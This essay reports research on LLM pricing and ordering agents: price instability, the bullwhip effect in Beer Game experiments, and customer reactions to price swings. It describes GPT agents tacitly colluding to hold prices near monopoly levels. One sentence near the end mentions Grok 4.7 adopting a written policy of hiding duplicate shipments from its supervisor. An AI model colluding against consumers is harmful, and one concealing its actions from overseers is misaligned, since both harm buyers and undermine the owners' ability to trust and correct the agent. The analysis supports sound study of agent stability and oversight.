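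Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), studied German petrol stations, inferring which had adopted pricing algorithms from abrupt changes in how they set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. This suggests that the algorithms' interaction raised margins, because better demand forecasts should also have helped a station that adopted alone. But the study is better evidence of weaker competition than of instability, because margins reflect how high prices are rather than how much they swing.

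### Do language-model sellers settle?

Language models can set prices without first practising for hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales for the last 100 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival.

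The agents reached prices above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, each tested in 21 runs. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Under the profit-focused instructions, total profits were close to those of a monopoly.

To see how the agents reacted to each other, Fish and colleagues fitted an equation to prices after round 100. For the profit-focused agents, it was roughly:

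price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price

If both sellers start $1 above their usual price, the equation predicts that they will be 59 cents above it after one round and 7 cents after five. Their reactions shrink a price gap like this, whereas the two booksellers' rules enlarged it by 27% a round. But the equation explains only about 21% of the variation in prices, so the agents also changed prices for other reasons.

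The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned price wars, 221 leaned towards avoiding them. Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulations to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while a plan to undercut lowered them by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's insights each time, which may account for some of the change. But the opposite effects of the two plans show that the agents acted on the plans' content.

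GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency in February 2026. Its median price was 1.72 with a unit cost of 1, between the competitive equilibrium price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

The most recent experiments find both steady prices and cycles. Bichler and colleagues compared agents that received different information. A "history agent" set one price every round after reading the raw record, including its rivals' prices. A "summary agent" read a digest of past results and gave a probability for each price on a list. The software then used those probabilities to draw a price. The highest allowed price was 0.36, and the competitive range ended at about 0.12.

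| Sellers | Runs | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two history agents | 5 | Remained high on average |
| Two summary agents, updating every 25 rounds | 10 | Fell quickly and stayed near the competitive range |
| One history agent and one summary agent, both seeing rival prices | 1 | Volatile for about 45 rounds, then near the maximum |
| The same pair, with rival prices hidden from the summary agent | 1 | Repeated cycles |
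| Three history agents | 1 | Fell repeatedly towards the competitive range and reset upwards |
| Four history agents | 1 | All at the maximum from round 74 |

In the fourth row, the history agent repeatedly returned to a high price. The summary agent had no access to those prices, but it was still making sales and raised its own price. The history agent then undercut it to win back customers before raising its price again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It resembles an Edgeworth cycle, but they don't claim it is an equilibrium, because they haven't tested whether either agent could have earned more with another rule. Some of the switching could therefore be a mistake.

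The agents' written reasoning suggests that at least part of this behaviour was deliberate. When prices were high, history agents often reasoned that a price cut would be profitable immediately but could lead the rival to charge less later, and they sometimes decided against the cut for that reason. Two other settings were each run once. In one, a history agent and a similar agent with summarised records, both using GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning, charged the maximum price in almost every round. In the other, two history agents using the same model with medium reasoning alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it.

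The results in the first two rows of the table are the most reliable. The other rows each come from a single run, so they show what can happen but not how often. They don't establish that a fourth seller stabilises a market, because another run with three sellers might also have settled.

### When strategies settle into a routine

A firm could also let its agent choose the whole business model. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* analyses an industry where every firm does this. Each agent has a catalogue that may contain trillions of possible business models. It predicts the results of each, picks the one it expects to be most valuable, and learns from what happens, but it never finds out what the rejected models would have earned.

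The paper proves that such a market eventually reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium, in which every agent predicts what it actually observes almost perfectly and makes a choice very close to the best one given its beliefs. Some of those beliefs may still be wrong, because no agent tests a business model that it expects to do badly. Similarly, the soap seller in the earlier example made accurate forecasts at $10 but never discovered that $15 was better. In the industry model, each firm's experience confirms its routine even though its rivals have been learning too.

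The predicted long-run problem is that agents get locked into one strategy, not that they keep switching. A manager can restart exploration by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but has little reason to while profits are high. The proof assumes that agents weigh evidence consistently. It doesn't cover a language model that loses its reasons for dropping a strategy or gives too much weight to a single failure, and such an agent might never settle.

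### Holding rivals' prices fixed

The causes of switching can be separated by experiment. If an agent switches because its rivals keep reacting to it, the switching should stop when they no longer react. Fish and colleagues showed that researchers can rewind a simulated market and rerun it with one change, which makes the following test practical:

1. Save the agent's instructions, notes and records from just before it began switching.
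2. Run several copies against rivals that react as before.
3. Run several more with every rival's price frozen, and repeat this at a high, a middling and a low price.
4. Run a further set in which the rivals' recorded prices play back day by day, whatever the agent does.
5. Count changes of strategy, not just changes of price.

| Rivals react | Rivals frozen | Recorded prices played back | Likely cause |
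|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Steady | Steady | The sellers' reactions to each other |
| Switching | Steady | Switching | The agent's response to moving prices, even without a feedback loop |
| Switching | Switching | Switching | The agent itself, or noise in its sales |

The bookseller profnath would pass, since its price would stop moving as soon as bordeebook's did. A shop that judges each strategy by one day's takings would fail, because it can keep switching without any rivals. The invented shop that tried the other strategy after every day below $95 had no rivals and still switched on 49% of days. The experimenter would also have to remove the random variation in demand to tell whether an unstable agent or noisy sales caused the switching.

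The soap shops show why testing against one frozen price isn't enough. If the rival stays at $10, a shop following the table charges $9 every time. If the rival stays at $5, the shop keeps choosing at random between $5 and $10 and changes its price on 43% of its turns. Its rule was a good reply to a rival that would eventually raise its price, and it can't detect that this one never will. A test only at $5 would make the shop look unstable for reasons unrelated to its behaviour in the real market.

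Some existing experiments come close to this test. When GPT-4 was the only seller, Fish and colleagues found that it settled at the best price in all 12 runs. When they erased its plans and insights after every round, it did so in only six. Rivals can't have caused the other six failures, but those failures may not have been price swings, since an agent can also fail by settling at the wrong price. The single-agent pricing benchmark in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) could provide a baseline for newer models.

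Bichler and colleagues also tested a rival that reacts to sales by a fixed rule. The rival raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a day without any. A history agent matched the rival's price from the third round onwards, and both reached the maximum price in round 21 and stayed there. In this single run, a language model's pricing became steady when its rival was predictable. Against a learning algorithm that kept undercutting it slightly, a history agent held a high price for about 200 rounds and then abandoned it.

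Rivals can also change their rules, and neither frozen nor replayed prices would reveal this. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market where AI sellers sustain high prices until one person goes back to setting prices by hand. If that person was earning no more than the median profit and now uses a rule that learns well over time, the average market price is at most (1 + ln N)/N of the maximum, where N is the number of sellers. With ten sellers, that is 33%. The other agents may all cut their prices sharply without changing strategy. But if they can recognise that person's rule and adapt to it, prices can stay high.

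The owner of a real shop can freeze the shop's own prices for a week or two. If competitors' prices then stop moving, they were probably reacting to the shop's agent. If they keep moving, the competitors may be reacting to one another or to wholesale costs. The owner can't freeze competitors' prices, so would then need a simulation to find out whether the agent would have switched even if those prices had stayed fixed.

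## What instability itself costs

Switching can do harm of its own, whatever causes it. To separate that harm from the harm of a bad strategy, suppose both of the invented shop's strategies earned $100 a day. The agent could not choose badly, so its regret would be zero. But if it alternated every day, it would pay the $15 switching cost each time and keep only $85 a day.

This calculation assumes that the damage is the same for every switch. Damage can also build up from one switch to the next, because each strategy starts from the situation the other left. Alternating between two good strategies can then produce a far worse result than following either one alone.

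### Two safe rules that fail together

In a simple model of a shop, let x be the amount by which stock exceeds its target, and y the amount by which the price exceeds its normal level, both in arbitrary units. The shop can follow either of two rules:

Price rule: dx/dt = −0.1x + y and dy/dt = −10x − 0.1y

Order rule: dx/dt = −0.1x + 10y and dy/dt = −x − 0.1y

Here dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which stock and price change. Under both rules, stock builds up when the price is high, and the shop lowers its price when it has too much stock. Under the price rule, the shop makes large price changes in response to stock. Under the order rule, it makes small price changes but orders much more stock when the price is high and much less when it is low. The matrix is [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] for the price rule and [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]] for the order rule.

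Either rule works if the shop sticks to it. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −0.1 ± i√10, so stock and price swing around their targets and gradually settle. Each full swing takes about two units of time, and the swings shrink by about 10% per unit.

Now suppose the shop starts with one unit too much stock and a normal price, and changes rules after every quarter of a swing.

| Quarter swings completed | Rule just used | Stock above target | Price above normal |
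|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Price rule | 0 | −3.01 |
| 2 | Order rule | −9.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Price rule | 0 | 27.2 |
| 4 | Order rule | 82.0 | 0 |

Under either rule alone, the shop would have ended with only 0.82 units too much stock. The price rule turns a stock error into a price error √10 times as large, or about three times as large after the usual shrinkage. If the shop kept the price rule, the next quarter swing would turn that price error back into a small stock error. Switching to the order rule instead turns it into a stock error three times as large as the price error.

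The order of the switches matters. If the shop started with the order rule, each quarter swing would shrink the error to 30% of its previous size. But an agent under pressure could easily switch in the harmful order, because in that order the shop always switches to the rule that reacts more strongly to its current problem.

The shop can fix this by switching less often. While it stays with one rule for a time t, the combined error is multiplied by at most √10 × e^(−0.1t). That factor is below 1 when t is more than 11.5 units, or nearly six full swings, so the error then shrinks whatever the timing. With the worst possible timing, stays of 11.4 units would each increase the error by about 1%.

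Engineers call a minimum stay of this kind a dwell time. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the minimum has to hold only on average. The number of switches between times s and t must satisfy:

switches ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time and N₀ is an allowance for bursts of switching. For any finite set of stable linear rules, a long enough τ keeps the system stable, whatever the value of N₀. With τ = 14 days and N₀ = 2, a shop could switch at most eight times in 12 weeks, but it could make two of them on the same day.

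Hespanha and Morse also showed that hysteresis can produce such an average without a fixed waiting time. Their supervisor program keeps a score for each option, based on past prediction errors that gradually fade. It switches only when the current option's score is at least 1 + h times the best one. Apart from the allowance for bursts, the average time between switches is then at least:

ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

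Here m is the number of options, and the scores fade at a rate of 2λ. If the scores lose 2% a day and h is 0.5, then with two options the average stay is at least ten days. With four options, that minimum falls to five days. An agent that forgets quickly or has many strategies therefore needs a larger margin.

A fixed waiting time can also be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse warn that in some nonlinear systems, the state can run away to infinity before a poor controller's minimum stay is over. Similarly, a shop that loses money on every order needs to be able to change strategy before its two weeks are up. The example with two linear equations proves that alternating between good strategies can be disastrous, but it can't be used to estimate the damage to an actual business, because real customers don't follow those equations.

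### Passing the swings to suppliers

Some of the damage may never appear in the shop's accounts. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while shops' orders for them fluctuated a lot and wholesalers' orders even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. As Chen, Drezner and colleagues explain in *The Bullwhip Effect*, the larger swings force suppliers to keep more stock or spare capacity.

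Their analysis shows how a shop can cause the effect just by revising its forecast. Suppose the shop's target stock is L times its average daily sales over the last p days, where L is the lead time, the number of days a delivery takes. Every day it orders what it sold the day before, plus any increase in the target. If Dₜ is the demand on day t, the order on day t is:

qₜ = (1 + L/p) × Dₜ₋₁ − (L/p) × Dₜ₋ₚ₋₁

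The second term appears because the oldest day drops out of the average. If demand on one day tells nothing about demand on another, the two variances add up, and the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of two days and a five-day average, selling ten extra boxes on one day raises the next order by 14. When that day leaves the average five days later, the order is four boxes below normal. The variance of orders is 2.12 times the variance of sales, compared with 1.22 times for a 20-day average. If the shop also adjusts a safety stock, these ratios are lower bounds.

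The effect grows along the chain. Suppose a wholesaler and a manufacturer follow the same rule as the shop, with the same lead time, and see only the orders they receive. The variance of each firm's orders, relative to customer demand, is then:

| Averaging window | Shop | Wholesaler | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.12 | 5.12 | 13.5 |
| 20 days | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.90 |

The averaging window is a kind of evaluation window, and shortening it makes the shop react more to chance. With a one-day window, the formula gives a ratio of 13 for the shop alone. The real figure would differ because the formula assumes the shop can return unwanted stock for free, which it would often do with a window that short.

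A shop that never revised its target would order exactly what it sold and cause no bullwhip effect. But it would run short if demand rose permanently, so the aim is to revise slowly enough to tell a lasting change from a busy day.

Chen and colleagues also list price changes as a cause, because customers buy more during a promotion and less after it. Suppose a shop sells an average of 60 boxes a day at a discount and 40 at premium prices, with a standard deviation of 8 under both. If it spends half its days on each policy, the variance of its daily sales rises from 64 to 164. Its supplier faces the same increase even if the shop orders exactly what it sells. Tewari's penalty for changing a plan is meant to represent this kind of loss to other people.

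### Language models in the Beer Game

Researchers often study the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order. Excess stock and late deliveries both cost money. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models and ran the same 25-week game 30 times.

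With GPT-5 mini, the total cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run, even though customer demand was identical in every run. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, but orders further up the chain varied much more, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. These differences appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers to each question didn't help.

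Variation between runs does not directly measure thrashing, because each run could have been fairly steady. Unstable results can also be good. Qwen-3 4B's costs varied considerably from run to run, but averaged 77% less than those of student teams.

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the relative spread of costs halved. But the training could have improved the model's judgement as well as its steadiness, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from steadiness alone. A budget cap is more informative because it only prevents very large orders. It reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, which suggests that those orders were themselves expensive.

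People don't necessarily do better. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that teams of DeepSeek and GPT models produced a clear bullwhip effect, but that the variance of their orders was far lower on average than in two studies of human players. The average variance was 1,148 and 8,434 in the human studies, compared with 29 to 58 for the models. A few extreme players explain most of that gap, since the medians were much closer, at 20 and 31 in the human studies and 12 to 23 for the models.

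Newer models can smooth demand instead of amplifying it. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, had four recent models run a similar supply chain that imported its goods through a port. In normal weather, every firm's orders varied less than customer demand in all four chains. But all four chains cost more to run than with a simple rule of ordering up to a fixed target, mainly because some models held too much stock.

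In other runs, the agents received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. A later update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Joo and colleagues compared the agents' extra orders with those under a simple rule, where only the importer prepared and added just the stock it could expect to lose.

| Model running all four firms | Cost above the simple rule, normal weather | Extra orders if the risk rose to 70% (simple rule = 1) | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
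|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 0.9 | +3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 1.8 | +4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 3.3 | +7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 2.4 | +16% |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but the warning raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten sequences of customer demand. The warning didn't measurably help any model, even when the port did close. With Sonnet, the wholesaler stocked up by depleting the importer's stock, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled in the runs where the risk rose and the port closed. So an agent that orders steadily in calm conditions can still overreact to a single warning, and its partners may suffer most.

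In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), the orders of retailers run by small models varied far more than customer demand, with 7 to 25 times the variance. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although customers wanted about 12 every time. The models had no reason to order in batches, since an order carried no fixed fee. These swings in orders don't show that the models changed strategy, however, because batching can be a consistent strategy.

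Amar's results could differ from Joo and colleagues' because Amar's models were smaller, each firm had its own score to protect, and each game lasted only 12 rounds. The swings in Amar's games hardly affected customers, because the retailers filled at least 94% of customer orders in every game. But the chain as a whole usually scored lower than it did under simple scripted rules.

### Customers who paid full price

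Price swings can damage a shop's relationship with its best customers. In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) ran a randomised experiment with over 50,000 customers of a retailer. Some customers received a catalogue with much deeper discounts than others did (an average of 62% versus 34%, according to *Time*).

Among customers who had previously paid full price, those who received the deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and 34% of them ordered nothing at all, compared with 27% of the others. The reaction was strongest among people who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, and average revenue from them fell by more than $90. Overall, the retailer lost about $155,000 in profit. Anderson and Simester found the same effect at a second company.

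A permanent price cut disappoints the customers who bought just before it. A shop that alternates weekly between premium prices and discounts disappoints a new group every two weeks, or 26 groups a year. This is an inference from the experiment, which compared large discounts with smaller ones and didn't test repeated reversals. Customers might also get used to frequent sales.

The cause of the reaction is also open to debate. Anderson and Simester attribute it to antagonism, while Time suggests that some customers may take a deep discount as a sign of poor quality. In another paper, *Long Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New versus Established Customers*, Anderson and Simester note that a promotion can reduce later orders without offending anyone, because customers may stock up or the low price may attract people who would never pay more. They report ruling out alternative explanations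 in the 2010 experiment.

Fairness matters even when prices don't change. In *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair*, Anderson and Simester (2008) tested prices with a mail-order clothing company and found that charging more for larger sizes reduced gross profit by 6–8%. But in the experiment in *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, charging customers different prices didn't generally antagonise them, though they were less likely to buy when someone else paid less. So price changes are not always harmful, and a shop can reduce the risk by avoiding deep discounts soon after full-price sales.

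### The flash crash and AI traders

Automated decisions can affect a whole market within minutes. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already lost over 4% that day fell another 5–6% and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted by TraderPlanet. The Dow Jones dropped nearly 1,000 points and closed 348 down, as reported in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

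The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traces the crash to a large automated sell order. One of its lessons, reprinted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that such an order can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores prices. Another is that selling programs and trading algorithms can interact in ways that quickly erode liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that important participants withdrew from the market and some securities traded at absurd prices.

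The crash is only partly analogous to thrashing. The program that set it off kept selling regardless of price, which is closer to lock-in than to erratic switching. The other traders' response is the more useful parallel. They stopped trading when they could no longer make sense of prices, and a supplier might similarly refuse credit to a shop whose orders keep swinging. But a small shop's switching can't remove the buyers from an entire market, and a supplier has days to call the owner, while the traders had only minutes.

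Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports on research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, who found that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The research concerns planned behaviour, but a thrashing agent that chases yesterday's results could become one of the speculators' victims. It would lose money to them on top of the trading fees from frequent switching, which the Alpha Arena example shows.

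### What a supervisor can no longer judge

Switching also makes an agent harder to supervise. An owner who approves a pricing strategy on Monday may want to check its results a week later. If the shop agent drops strategy A after any day when it takes in less than $80, A has only a 13% chance of lasting seven days. By the time the owner reviews the week, the agent has probably replaced the strategy, perhaps several times. The owner's approval then has little effect on what the agent does, and next week's prices are hard to predict.

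The agent's records can also make switching look effective when it does nothing. Suppose two identical strategies each earn an average of $100 a day, with a standard deviation of $30, and the agent switches after every day below $100. Those days average $76, while the days after them average $100, so the records show earnings rising by an average of $24 after a switch. They also show earnings falling by an average of $24 when the agent stays, because it stays only after days of $100 or more.

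An owner could discover the mistake by comparing average results over all the days on each strategy, because the averages would be equal. This comparison becomes unreliable if results arrive several days late or the market changes at the same time as the strategy. If a shop discounts whenever the town is quiet, discounts will coincide with poor sales in its records, whatever effect the discounts have.

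Large amounts of data don't necessarily solve this problem. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, studied an experiment that set 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 grocery stores. They concluded that the ordinary price changes in supermarket records aren't enough to measure how strongly customers respond to price. The stores weren't switching strategies erratically, so an agent that switches in response to its own sales could leave records at least as hard to interpret.

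Even a complete record of an agent's decisions can mislead, because results can vary widely between identical runs. Amar reran the same supply-chain games with the same model, settings and customer demand. In one pair of runs, the variance of the factory's orders was 6.9 times that of customer demand the first time and 113.4 times the second. A fire at the supplier appeared to make the swings in the factory's orders about six times as large in one set of runs, but to make almost no difference in the other.

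Amar also found that the software had recorded failed calls to the models as orders of zero. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 recorded decisions were failed calls. A supervisor reading the log would have blamed the agent for these orders, which it never placed.

These results are direct evidence that unstable systems are difficult to evaluate, but none of the supply-chain experiments included a human supervisor. Long and colleagues argue that firms can't trust an agent unless it gives similar recommendations for similar inputs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Researchers could test it directly by giving people the logs of steady and erratic agents with equal profits, then asking them to predict the next week's decisions and identify the better strategy.

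An agent that sticks to one strategy can still be dishonest, as Grok 4.7 was when it adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. But a supervisor has time to find a lasting policy and can forbid it, because it is a clear rule.

### Variation that earns its cost

Some instability is worth its drawbacks. The grocery prices in Bray and colleagues' study were deliberately varied at random, and they revealed what years of ordinary price changes could not, because random timing breaks the link between a price and the conditions that would normally lead a shop to choose it. The variation also follows a plan, so a supervisor can approve the whole experiment in advance and know when it will end.

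An agent that never reacts can also lose money, though in some settings it loses very little. Joo and colleagues tested simple rules for an importer's stock on 1,000 sequences of customer demand, each with a typhoon warning. A small increase in stock reduced expected costs by about 1% compared with ignoring the warning, but an increase eight times as large raised them by about 17%.

The balance would shift if ignoring a warning could bankrupt the shop, or if the agent could cancel its extra orders once the storm turned away. The models couldn't cancel orders in the simulation, so most of the unwanted stock came from orders they had placed during the first warning, before they knew which way the storm was heading.
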